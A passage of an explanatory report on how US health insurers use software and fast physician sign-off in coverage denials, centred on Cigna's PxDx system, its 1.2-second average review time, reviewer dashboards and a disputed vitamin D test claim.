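# Seconds-long human review of automated health insurance denials

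## How insurers decide coverage and where software enters

For many costly treatments, US health insurers first check that the plan covers the service and that the patient needs it. A doctor working for the insurer usually has to sign any refusal on medical grounds, but software now does much of the sorting before the doctor signs. Records from one insurer, Cigna, showed doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial of a certain kind, involving bills for treatment patients had already received. That speed raises the question of whether the doctors were exercising judgement at all. Most of the public argument is about approval in advance, which is a separate process.

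In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, and in post-treatment claim review it decides whether to pay the bill. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by health policy researchers at KFF, also distinguishes concurrent review, which takes place during treatment. Any of these decisions can depend on medical necessity, meaning whether a treatment is clinically appropriate for the patient under the plan's terms. An insurer can also refuse for non-medical reasons, for example because the plan excludes the service. A denial is a refusal to cover a service in whole or in part; statutes call it an adverse determination.

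Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on waste. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites studies suggesting that prior authorization can lower costs without harming the quality of care. It can also delay or block care that patients need, and it takes up a good deal of staff time at medical practices.

### The path of one request

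Suppose a doctor wants 14 sessions of physical therapy for a patient recovering from a knee operation. Staff at the practice check whether the plan requires prior authorization. If it does, they send the insurer the diagnosis, the procedure codes and the relevant parts of the medical record. At intake, the insurer or its contractor matches the request to the member and checks that the file is complete. A program then compares the request with the plan's criteria and, if the request meets them, may approve it immediately without anyone at the insurer opening the file.

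Otherwise the request goes to a person, commonly a nurse, who can approve it or ask the practice for missing notes but usually cannot refuse it on medical grounds. If the request still seems to fall short, it goes to a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide coverage. The medical director might allow 10 of the 14 sessions, an example of a partial denial from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run, 73% of denials in 2024 refused the whole request.

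After a denial, the insurer sends a letter giving its reason and explaining how to appeal. In an internal appeal, a different reviewer at the insurer looks at the case. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case can go to external review by a body independent of the plan. This happens automatically in Medicare Advantage, but in most other coverage someone has to request it. Few patients appeal, though those who do often win. The Los Angeles Times, in *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), described a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer refused a liver transplant several times. She got it approved with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, so software is now used on the patient's side too.

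Insurers usually make an initial decision quickly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a median response time of about one day for standard requests in 2025, when federal rules allowed 14 or 15 days. (For Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care, the limit fell to seven days in 2026.) The response time includes the hours a request waits in a queue, and the median combines requests that software cleared in seconds with requests that a doctor read, so it can't be used to work out how long a reviewer spent on a case.

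A bill that arrives after treatment goes through much the same process, except that the dispute is over who pays. Cigna's PxDx system, which matches billed procedures to accepted diagnoses, operates at this stage.

### Who sets the rules, and how often insurers refuse

Oversight depends on the type of insurance. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets the rules for Medicare Advantage. It also runs traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a short list of services. Since January 2026, a pilot program called WISeR has added to that list in six states, with AI companies as contractors. CMS and the states both oversee Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people on low incomes. State insurance departments supervise the policies that individuals buy for themselves and those that employers buy from an insurer. The Affordable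 Care Act (ACA) sets minimum federal standards for these policies, and states can add to them.

Many employers pay their workers' medical claims out of their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in one of these self-funded plans, according to KFF. The Department of Labor oversees the plans under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), and most state insurance law does not apply to them. Workers with a familiar insurer's name on their card may therefore lack protections their state has enacted.

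| Plan | Main authority | Latest published denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | 12% of standard requests, 2025 |
| Traditional Medicare | CMS | 22.9% of reviews, fiscal year 2024 |
| Medicaid managed care | CMS and the state | 14% of standard requests, 2025 |
| ACA Marketplace plans (HealthCare.gov) | State insurance department, above a federal minimum | 18% of standard requests, 2025 |
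| Self-funded employer plans | Department of Labor | None |

The rates come from KFF. The 2025 rates exclude prescription drugs and cover only the largest insurers in each market. The high rate in traditional Medicare is probably due to its short list of services subject to review, mostly items with a history of overuse and procedures that are often cosmetic. CMS completed 628,243 reviews there in fiscal year 2024, a small fraction of the number for private plans.

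Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, about 1.7 per member, and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. KFF's 12% denial rate for 2025 is not directly comparable, because it weights insurers by enrollment rather than by number of requests. Weighting by enrollment gives much less weight to the many approvals at Elevance, which handled 3.0 requests per member in 2024 and denied 4.2% of them. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer, handled only 1.0 per member and denied 12.8%. Denial rates also depend on which services an insurer chooses to review, so one that requires authorization for routine services will approve most requests.

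Five big insurers each denied more than 10% of standard requests in most of their government-program and Marketplace plans, according to a Bloomberg analysis carried by the Los Angeles Times. Those companies insure more than 160 million people altogether, but the new federal data leave out their commercial plans outside the Marketplace, which is the largest gap in the figures.

### The jobs software does

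In this process, "AI" can mean software that approves a request immediately, routes it to a person, recommends that the person deny it, or drafts the text of the denial.

Optum Rx, the UnitedHealth Group company that manages drug benefits, has a system called PreCheck Prior Authorization that can approve requests for drug coverage at once. Optum's *Automating the prior authorization process* (2024) describes the steps. The prescriber submits a request from the patient's electronic record. PreCheck determines whether it can handle the request, retrieves the relevant clinical data from the record and uses them to answer the plan's questions. If the answers meet the criteria, it sends an approval. UnitedHealth Group's *Optum Rx automates prior authorization process for prescription drugs* (2024) gives a median time of 29 seconds, down from 8.5 hours. The same announcement gives 15 to 20 minutes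 for the old manual process with one class of diabetes drugs. The minutes are presumably staff time and the hours waiting time, but the company does not explain the difference.

The 29 seconds are a computer's processing time, with no human confirmation, and they apply only to requests that pass. When PreCheck cannot establish that a request meets the criteria, the prescriber has to answer the questions by hand, and clinical staff make the final decision on any denial. In the pilot, PreCheck automatically approved 25% of the applicable requests. The system has since grown, and Optum (2025) announced that it would cover more than 45 drugs and 20 health systems by January 2026. Optum also claimed 100% accuracy at the Cleveland Clinic without saying how it had measured accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, repeated the figure of under 30 seconds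 in April 2026. All these numbers come from the company. Even if they are correct, they have no bearing on Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which is an average for doctors signing denials.

Insurers can use the same test to route requests, approving those that pass and sending those that fail to a reviewer's queue. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators, includes one insurer's description of a model that works this way. The insurer capitalized "NOT" before "to deny authorizations".

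Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, describe other tools that go further. These assess whether a patient meets the requirements, then generate a recommendation and the accompanying correspondence, so the reviewer starts from a proposed answer. Insurers also told NAIC about tools, some in use and some still under study, that extract passages from scanned records or summarize clinical notes for the reviewer. A summary can leave out a detail that would have justified the treatment, and Mello and colleagues worry that it may suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has looked at anything else.

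NAIC's survey covered 93 mostly large insurers in 16 states, with answers due in January 2025, and 84% of them used AI somewhere in the business. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 (68%) said they were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and 29 had it in production. Only 9 (12%) said the same for denial, with 4 in production. In employer coverage, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), similarly counted 45 of 66 large-group insurers for approval and 5 for denial in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

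The 68% therefore includes companies that were still only researching the technology. When asked another question in the survey, about prior authorization in general, only 18 insurers reported having AI in production, while Mello and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that 37% used it. These figures do not fully agree, but a share between a fifth and two fifths seems defensible for early 2025. The share is probably higher now, since 16 insurers expected to start within a year.

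The NAIC survey counted only systems that learn patterns from data, not programs that follow preset rules. A fixed list of procedures and accepted diagnoses would therefore probably not count as AI, even if it produced many denials. The survey also did not cover Medicare Advantage or Medicaid, where the counts of denials are best.

### How software can shape denials without issuing them

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. Cigna and Aetna have maintained that they never use AI to deny care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. DeVeydt's claim about approvals seems inconsistent with PreCheck, unless the company does not regard PreCheck as AI. The industry's two main associations, AHIP and BCBSA, made a similar claim to state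 regulators in June 2026. Their *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026) has the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" and repeats a pledge that a licensed clinician will review every prior authorization denial on clinical grounds. By CMS's count, 58 insurers made that pledge in June 2025.

Insurers can be telling the truth when they say their software does not deny requests, because a program that can only approve a request or pass it to a person cannot deny one. But if every request goes through such a program first, only those it does not approve can end in a medical denial, so its criteria determine which patients risk one. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners made this argument to TechTarget. Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so Sutter has a side in the dispute, but the argument is a matter of logic and holds regardless of who makes it.

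When software approves more requests, people deny a larger share of those they review, even if they are no stricter, because fewer easy approvals reach them. According to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), insurers told regulators in August 2025 that about 20% of approvals for complete files came within minutes, and that they aimed for 80% in 2027. As a rough example, suppose that 12 of 100 requests with complete files end in denial, and that software alone makes all the fast approvals. At 20%, software approves about 18 requests and people deny 12 of the remaining 82, or roughly one in seven. At 80%, software approves about 70 and people deny 12 of the remaining 30, or two in five. The real proportions may differ, partly because the insurers' pledge never defines "real time", an objection raised in the National Health Law Program's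 *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*.

The best argument for this arrangement is that a medical director with 30 files to read instead of 82 could give each one far more attention, if the insurer allows the time. A person has made the decision if the director reads the file and is prepared to overrule the denial that the routing implies, but if the director signs whatever arrives, failing the software's test amounts to a denial.

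The pledge covers only prior authorization requests denied on clinical grounds. It does not apply when an insurer reviews a bill after treatment or when software rejects a request for a service the plan excludes. According to KFF, the Labor Department alleged in a case since settled that a large plan administrator had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity in each one.

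## What the recorded review times measure

Insurers seldom publish how long their doctors spend on a case. Most of what is public comes from internal Cigna spreadsheets from early 2022 and from company documents that a Senate subcommittee obtained. The recorded times range from about a second for claims reviewed after treatment to several minutes for prior authorization requests.

### How a bill goes through PxDx

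ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published the 1.2-second figure with The Capitol Forum in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The article traces PxDx to Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited around 2010 to find savings. Normally a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna simply paid for them.

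Muney's team listed tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each. When a doctor's office bills for a test, it submits a code for the test and a code for the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that test. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Cigna says more than 200 diagnosis codes qualify for vitamin D tests. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs electronically. The patient gets a letter saying the test was not medically necessary. The doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, or the office or the patient can appeal.

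Accounts differ on what the medical director does before signing a denial. Former employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. Muney said on the record that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna's lawyers say directors approved a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The lawyers do not say that directors opened the patient's medical record.

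In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system that takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars. A company presentation included an estimate that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also included a warning of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A conventional review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded the savings from each denial, so the plan could save money only if doctors spent almost no time on each one. It also helped that Cigna expected few appeals, estimating in another document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

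### What 1.2 seconds is an average of

ProPublica's figures for individual doctors come from a spreadsheet that lists Cigna's medical directors and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each handled. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the company total covers the same two months, as seems likely, these three doctors signed most of the denials.

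At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time across the whole company. The director who signed 121,000 would have needed about 40 hours. January and February 2022 had about 40 working days, so that director averaged about 3,000 denials a day, which would have taken roughly an hour.

If the directors had spent four minutes on each claim, the time Cigna's records give for a prior authorization request, they would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full time on nothing else. Cigna shared its productivity figures with a little over 70 medical directors. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would require hiring many more doctors, and these figures support that.

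One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." That is 0.2 seconds per claim, six times as fast as the average. At that speed, the busiest director could have finished two months of denials in less than seven hours. But this figure is one anonymous person's rough estimate. The average may also include time for loading each batch or pausing over an odd claim.

In a batch sign-off, a reviewer approves many software-generated denials with a single action, so there is no separate time to record for each claim. The average time per claim is the time spent on the batch, or on a whole session, divided by the number of claims in it. A director who spends a minute on a batch of 50 averages 1.2 seconds per claim. The director might have skimmed the whole list, spent 30 seconds on each of two doubtful claims and ignored the other 48, or answered an email before clicking.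 The average is the same in each case, and most of the claims may have received no attention.

The average does limit the total attention the claims could have received. A hundred hours is 6,000 minutes, so at most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 2%, could have had a full minute of a doctor's time, and only if the other 98% had none.

Cigna disputes both the batch signing and the 1.2-second figure. The patients' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed denials in batches, and Cigna's formal answer denies the paragraph containing that allegation. In the joint scheduling report, Cigna says that evidence exchanged in the lawsuit will show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate, but it has not offered another. If doctors did open the claims one at a time, 1.2 seconds would be the actual time spent on each claim, which would be even harder to defend, so Cigna's position depends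 on the figure being far too low. Even at 30 seconds per claim, the reviews would have taken 2,500 hours instead of 100.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna first responded to ProPublica by calling the reporting "biased and incomplete." It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It defended itself more fully in a July press release, Cigna (2023), and on a web page titled *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*.

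Cigna says PxDx applies after treatment, so it is not prior authorization and never denies anyone care. It applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, that are medically necessary only for certain diagnoses. Cigna says PxDx is meant to pay doctors faster. By its account, it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the service. Cigna says the software matches codes and uses no AI, machine learning or algorithm, and that Medicare and other insurers do something similar. It says that when the codes don't match, a medical director reviews the claim and is available to discuss it with the treating doctor. It also says that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that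 the directors have no incentive to deny claims.

The records are consistent with much of Cigna's account. Nothing in them suggests that Cigna used PxDx before treatment or for expensive care, and former employees also said that the services typically cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna's percentages are plausible too. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about 5 million claims in two months. If they were 1% of all claims, Cigna handled 30 million in that time, or about ten a year for each of the 18 million people in its plans. At the pace of early 2022, that 1% would still be 1.8 million denials a year.

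Cigna is also right that PxDx is not AI in the sense state regulators used in their survey, but it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense because it applies a fixed procedure to every claim. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but, more importantly, admitted that it has used PxDx to determine whether services are medically necessary. So these are denials on medical grounds, for which insurers usually need a doctor.

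The claim about faster payment is only partly true. Automatic payment is faster when the alternative is waiting for a nurse. But Cigna was already paying for the nerve test without review, and in its presentation it justified the change by the money that new denials would save. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica, "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." Howrigon had no part in developing PxDx and now runs a company that helps doctors in disputes with insurers, but the presentation supports his account of this change.

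The records contain little information about who ends up paying. Most patients may well owe nothing extra, as Cigna maintains, although some could face higher costs, according to the nerve-test presentation, and one Maryland man received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. Muney said the savings came to billions of dollars and was certain they had helped Cigna's own profits.

The comparison with Medicare is harder to assess. Cigna says that Medicare also refuses bills that lack an accepted diagnosis code, but ProPublica says that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims without rejecting payment on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right, the comparison supports denying such claims automatically and disclosing that, but doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds.

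The records conflict most with Cigna's statement that medical directors review the claims. A director who knows the policies for 50 services might recognize a wrong code at a glance, which would check the software's matching but not whether a particular patient needed the test. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked basic information about the patient. In the joint scheduling report, Cigna defends itself by citing a sentence in ProPublica's article that describes PxDx as a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to reject. That sentence comes from a passage giving Muney's view of the system, and Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

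### Four minutes for a prior authorization request

Cigna's medical directors also decide prior authorization requests, for which the recorded times are in minutes. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Debby Day had been a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years when, she said, her managers warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. The reporters also examined the monthly dashboards Cigna sent its directors for January and February 2022. These counted each director's cases and gave every type of task a handle time, the minutes an insurer records or allots for one case.

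| Task | Time per case | Cases in eight hours at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization request | 4 minutes | 120 |
| Most drug requests | 2 to 5 minutes | 96 to 240 |
| Hospital discharge decision | 4.5 minutes | 107 |
| PxDx denial, after treatment | 1.2 seconds | 24,000 |

Cigna said that a handle time was the average time its directors took to reach a decision. Day and others said it was the most time directors were supposed to spend. Some of Cigna's internal messages fit Day's version better. In 2019 Day's manager wrote of the "allotment allowed for certain cases", and a human resources employee later told Day that the manager had to hold everyone to the metrics.

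Each director also had a score on the dashboard. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula:

score = (number of cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ hours worked

For example, a director who works 150 hours in a month and decides 1,575 four-minute requests gets credit for 105 hours, a score of 70%. The formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but it did not identify an error in either. A formula with an important error would be unlikely to match so many scores.

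In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required her to reach 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors. If the same formula applied then, a director at 70% had about 5.7 minutes of working time, including meetings and training, for each four-minute request. So a director could spend 15 minutes on a hard case by finishing others sooner. Some directors scored above 100%, meaning they averaged less than the handle time.

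Cigna may therefore be right that four minutes was an average, but that doesn't answer Day's complaint, because once a manager sets a target score, she has to keep up with other doctors' average pace. The formula gives no credit for extra minutes on a difficult case, so a careful doctor can spend every working hour on reviews and still score badly. Cigna described the metric as comparing time spent on medical judgement with time spent on other work, such as meetings, but this is accurate only for doctors who review cases at the standard speed.

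Cigna also said that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, not to evaluate performance. It later added that managers might use the score as "one data point" when a director differed greatly from colleagues. Day was put on a plan that set a target for her score and could have ended in her dismissal. Her manager had also told her in 2019 that transaction volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna replied that it did not tie pay to denials or to handle times. Both statements could be true, because the manager was writing about volume. But if the reporters' formula is right, handle times are part of how Cigna measured volume.

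The 1.2-second figure may itself be a handle time, though this is a guess because neither article explains how Cigna timed PxDx. The figure is exactly 0.02 minutes, and Cigna also reported its PxDx counts to the directors on a monthly spreadsheet. If it is an entry rounded to two decimal places, the real value could be from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds, which would put the total for 300,000 denials between 75 and 125 hours. The same dispute over whether it was an average or an allotment would then apply.

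Whether four minutes is enough depends partly on how much work a nurse has already done. Cigna's nurses could approve requests, so Day mostly saw those that a nurse had marked for denial or was unsure about. She said that the files increasingly contained errors. In one, the nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. In another, the nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. Day said that some colleagues pasted in the nurse's wording for the denial and moved on. She and another former director said that people at Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna said that it was unaware of the term, would not tolerate the practice and does not let directors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

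Day also believed that the quickest way to keep up was to deny. Cigna objected that approving everything would be far quicker, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and possibly a call to the treating doctor. That is reasonable when the director does all this from scratch. But when a nurse has already recommended denial and supplied the wording, approval may take longer, because the director has to find grounds to disagree. The published handle times do not separate approvals from denials, so they don't show which was quicker.

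There is also no published measure of accuracy to compare with the speeds. Day said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the directors' decisions, and that no one would tell them. Cigna calls her a "disgruntled former employee", and her account is one doctor's view, but emails, a recorded call and the dashboards support her main point, that her managers were pressing her to work faster.

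### What the Senate found at other insurers

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, then the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It covers 2019 to 2022 and focuses on prior authorization for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital after leaving an ordinary hospital.

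Its most specific evidence on review time comes from a UnitedHealthcare committee meeting in April 2021. Members heard that a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in internal tests. The tool directs a doctor or nurse to the relevant evidence in the file. According to the minutes, the tool alone was never a valid basis for a decision, and the reviewer still had to verify the evidence.

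The report does not give the total review time before or after the change, but because the tool saved six minutes per review, the average before it must have been more than six minutes. That is longer than Cigna's four minutes, although the UnitedHealthcare figure may include nurses' work and a different mix of requests.

The committee also considered a second tool, which approved some requests automatically and set others aside for people to review. Early tests had produced "faster handle times" and a higher denial rate. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the tool made reviews both faster and more accurate. However, the report gives no figures from the tests, so the size of either effect is unclear. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials. The committee tentatively approved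 the tool in May 2021.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate for nursing facilities alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period. The company's overall denial rate hardly changed, going from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone looking only at the published total would have missed the increase.

The evidence linking faster reviews to the additional denials is weak. During the same period, UnitedHealthcare handed its post-acute cases to naviHealth, a sister company with its own prediction software, nH Predict. This change could account for much of the rise. The other insurers do not show a consistent pattern either. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that emphasized the cost of these hospitals. It is unclear from the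 subcommittee's documents whether software played any part. At CVS, software was approving 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgeries and other procedures by late 2022, but only 11% of those for admission to a facility or a longer stay. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly steady.

CVS's documents also give a rough idea of its reviewers' workload. In January 2019, the company expected requests for procedures in the division that included Medicare Advantage to rise by 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. That would mean about 28% more requests for each reviewer if people had to read them all. But CVS planned for software to approve more of them, so reviewers could have had more or less time for each remaining case.

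A cost estimate from October 2022 is more informative. Based on reviewers' salaries and time, CVS calculated that automatically approving up to 174,000 initial reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per review. At an illustrative rate of $100 per hour of staff time, each review would have taken about 45 minutes, most of it probably a nurse's work. The medical director's share could still have been short, but the review as a whole took much longer than a few seconds.

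According to the same presentation, 225,000 denials of inpatient care saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. That is about 80 times what Cigna expected to save on each nerve-test denial. PxDx made sense for Cigna because the claims were too cheap to be worth a doctor's time. With $11,000 at stake, an insurer can easily afford a proper review, though it also has much more to gain from a denial.

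### What has emerged since

The federal data that KFF analyzed in August 2026 do not include the time reviewers spend on a case. New figures for PxDx are more likely to come from the patients' lawsuits against Cigna. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the California case, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The stipulation contains no review times. In October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The stipulation's proposed schedule gives Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The timing data behind the 1.2 seconds may become public through these filings.

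No public record has turned up of a human reviewer deciding prior authorization requests in seconds. The closest evidence is the former directors' description of "click and close", which included no times, and the dashboard scores above 100%, which imply an average below the allotted minutes. Muney said he had built a bulk-denial system at UnitedHealthcare, similar to PxDx, before he joined Cigna, and insurance executives told ProPublica that such systems have existed throughout the industry. No review times from those systems are public. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that fast reviews don't happen, because Cigna's times became known only after reporters obtained its internal spreadsheets.

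## Judging a patient's case compared with applying a rule

Whether 1.2 seconds could be enough to review a denial depends on the kind of decision. A medical director can see in a second that a bill lists the same operation twice, but can't read a patient's history in that time.

### Which denials need a clinician

An individual determination is based on the patient's history and circumstances. In its instructions to traditional Medicare contractors, *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024), CMS requires a licensed professional to obtain the medical record and use "clinical review judgment" to decide whether a service was medically necessary. The reviewer first combines the notes, test results and medications into a picture of the patient over time, then compares that picture with the coverage criteria. Nurses, therapists and doctors can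 all do this, but none of them may use clinical judgement to override a policy requirement.

Some denials need no clinician because they result from a coding check, which tests whether the provider filled in the bill correctly. For example, if a provider bills the male and female versions of the same procedure for one patient at one session, Medicare's automatic "edits" refuse one of the two codes. Such denials are based on incorrect coding, not medical necessity, according to CMS's *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Correspondence Language Manual* (2026).

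A program can apply a benefit limit just by counting. Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota, for example, pays for one vitamin D test per benefit year. But the insurer classes tests beyond its limits as not medically necessary, so it can deny a test as medically unnecessary when nobody has made a medical assessment.

A coverage policy applied without exceptions is harder to classify. When a Medicare policy uses words such as "never" or "only if", CMS tells reviewers to make no exceptions and give no individual consideration. Applying the policy takes no clinical skill if the bill contains every fact it depends on. But some policies require that a simpler treatment has already failed, so someone has to check the record for this, even though the policy leaves no discretion once the answer is known.

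Cigna has admitted that it uses PxDx to determine medical necessity, so it can't defend the system as a coding check. It has to argue that a fixed policy can decide medical necessity from the codes on a bill.

### The argument that doctors judged in advance

The best defence of fast sign-off is that a medical denial does need a doctor's judgement, but doctors already exercised it when they studied the research and wrote the coverage policy. On this view, the policy defines what counts as medically necessary, so matching a claim to it is mechanical, and the signature only records a judgement made before the claim arrived.

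Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has worked as a medical necessity reviewer, defended Cigna in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. Hirsch compared a medical director's signature on a denial to a chief executive's signature on a paycheck. Employees know that the payroll system, not the chief executive, calculated their pay. Hirsch added that it would be fair to attribute the denial to a director who had helped write the policy.

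Deciding by rule has important advantages. Patients with the same facts get the same answer, whereas two directors reading one file might disagree. Doctors can look up a published policy before ordering a test. A policy based on many studies may also be more reliable than one reviewer's opinion.

The paycheck comparison works as a defence only if the system has all the relevant information. A chief executive can sign paychecks without checking them because the payroll system has the hours, the rate and the deductions, which are all that matter. If the system had no field for overtime, the signature wouldn't mean that anyone had considered overtime. Likewise, if the codes leave out something that matters, a medical director's signature doesn't mean that anyone has considered it.

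### Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test

Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old physician from Maryland, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. He had persistent bone pain in the fall of 2021, which was in his hips according to Physicians Practice's *Coding tricks to avoid payer denials* (2023). His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the blood test confirmed it. Early in 2022, Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". ProPublica found that the medical director who signed the denial letter had denied 121,000 PxDx claims in two months.

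Van Terheyden appealed, but a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial in April, explaining, "Records did not show you had a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency." Doctors normally need a test to document a deficiency. Van Terheyden then asked for external review. In late June, seven months after the test, a doctor working for an independent company, MCMC, read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

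The reason in the April letter closely matches a criterion in later versions of Cigna's policy, *Vitamin D Testing* (2024) and *Vitamin D Testing* (2026). Both cover testing for patients with a "previously documented" deficiency or a "known or suspected" excess. Cigna will therefore pay to test a 58-year-old with no listed condition if the doctor suspects too much vitamin D, but not if the doctor suspects too little.

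The doctor who handled the appeal apparently looked at some records, since the letter refers to them, and presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, but still upheld the denial. The decision changed only when a reviewer asked whether this patient needed the test, instead of whether his history met Cigna's criterion. More time would probably not have helped van Terheyden unless the reviewer was also willing to depart from that criterion.

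Hirsch raises a good objection to the external review. The MCMC doctor wrote that the test "confirms the diagnosis", but coverage should depend on what the treating doctor knew when ordering the test. A normal result would not have made the order less reasonable. However, according to Physicians Practice, the reviewer also relied on the severe bone pain, which the treating doctor knew about.

RACmonitor's article also points out that the diagnosis code on the claim is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Cigna applied its own list correctly. The external reviewer may have been too generous. Van Terheyden's treatment was a vitamin supplement, which a doctor could have suggested without a test, and Cigna maintains that testing people without a listed diagnosis doesn't change what doctors recommend. But two doctors who looked beyond the codes reached opposite conclusions, so clinical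 judgement could differ on this case.

It might have been easier to get the bill paid by resubmitting the claim with a different diagnosis code. The 2026 policy accepts vitamin D deficiency as a diagnosis, and so did Cigna's 2018 list, which the laboratory company CPL reproduced in its *Advanced Subscriber Notice (ASN) Regarding Insurance Coverage* (2018). If the deficiency was also on the list in 2022, the doctor's office could probably have used that code, because the test had found one. A patient with the same pain and a normal result could not have used it. Payment would then have depended on what the test found, which is the kind of hindsight Hirsch objects to.

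### Whether the policy covers every circumstance

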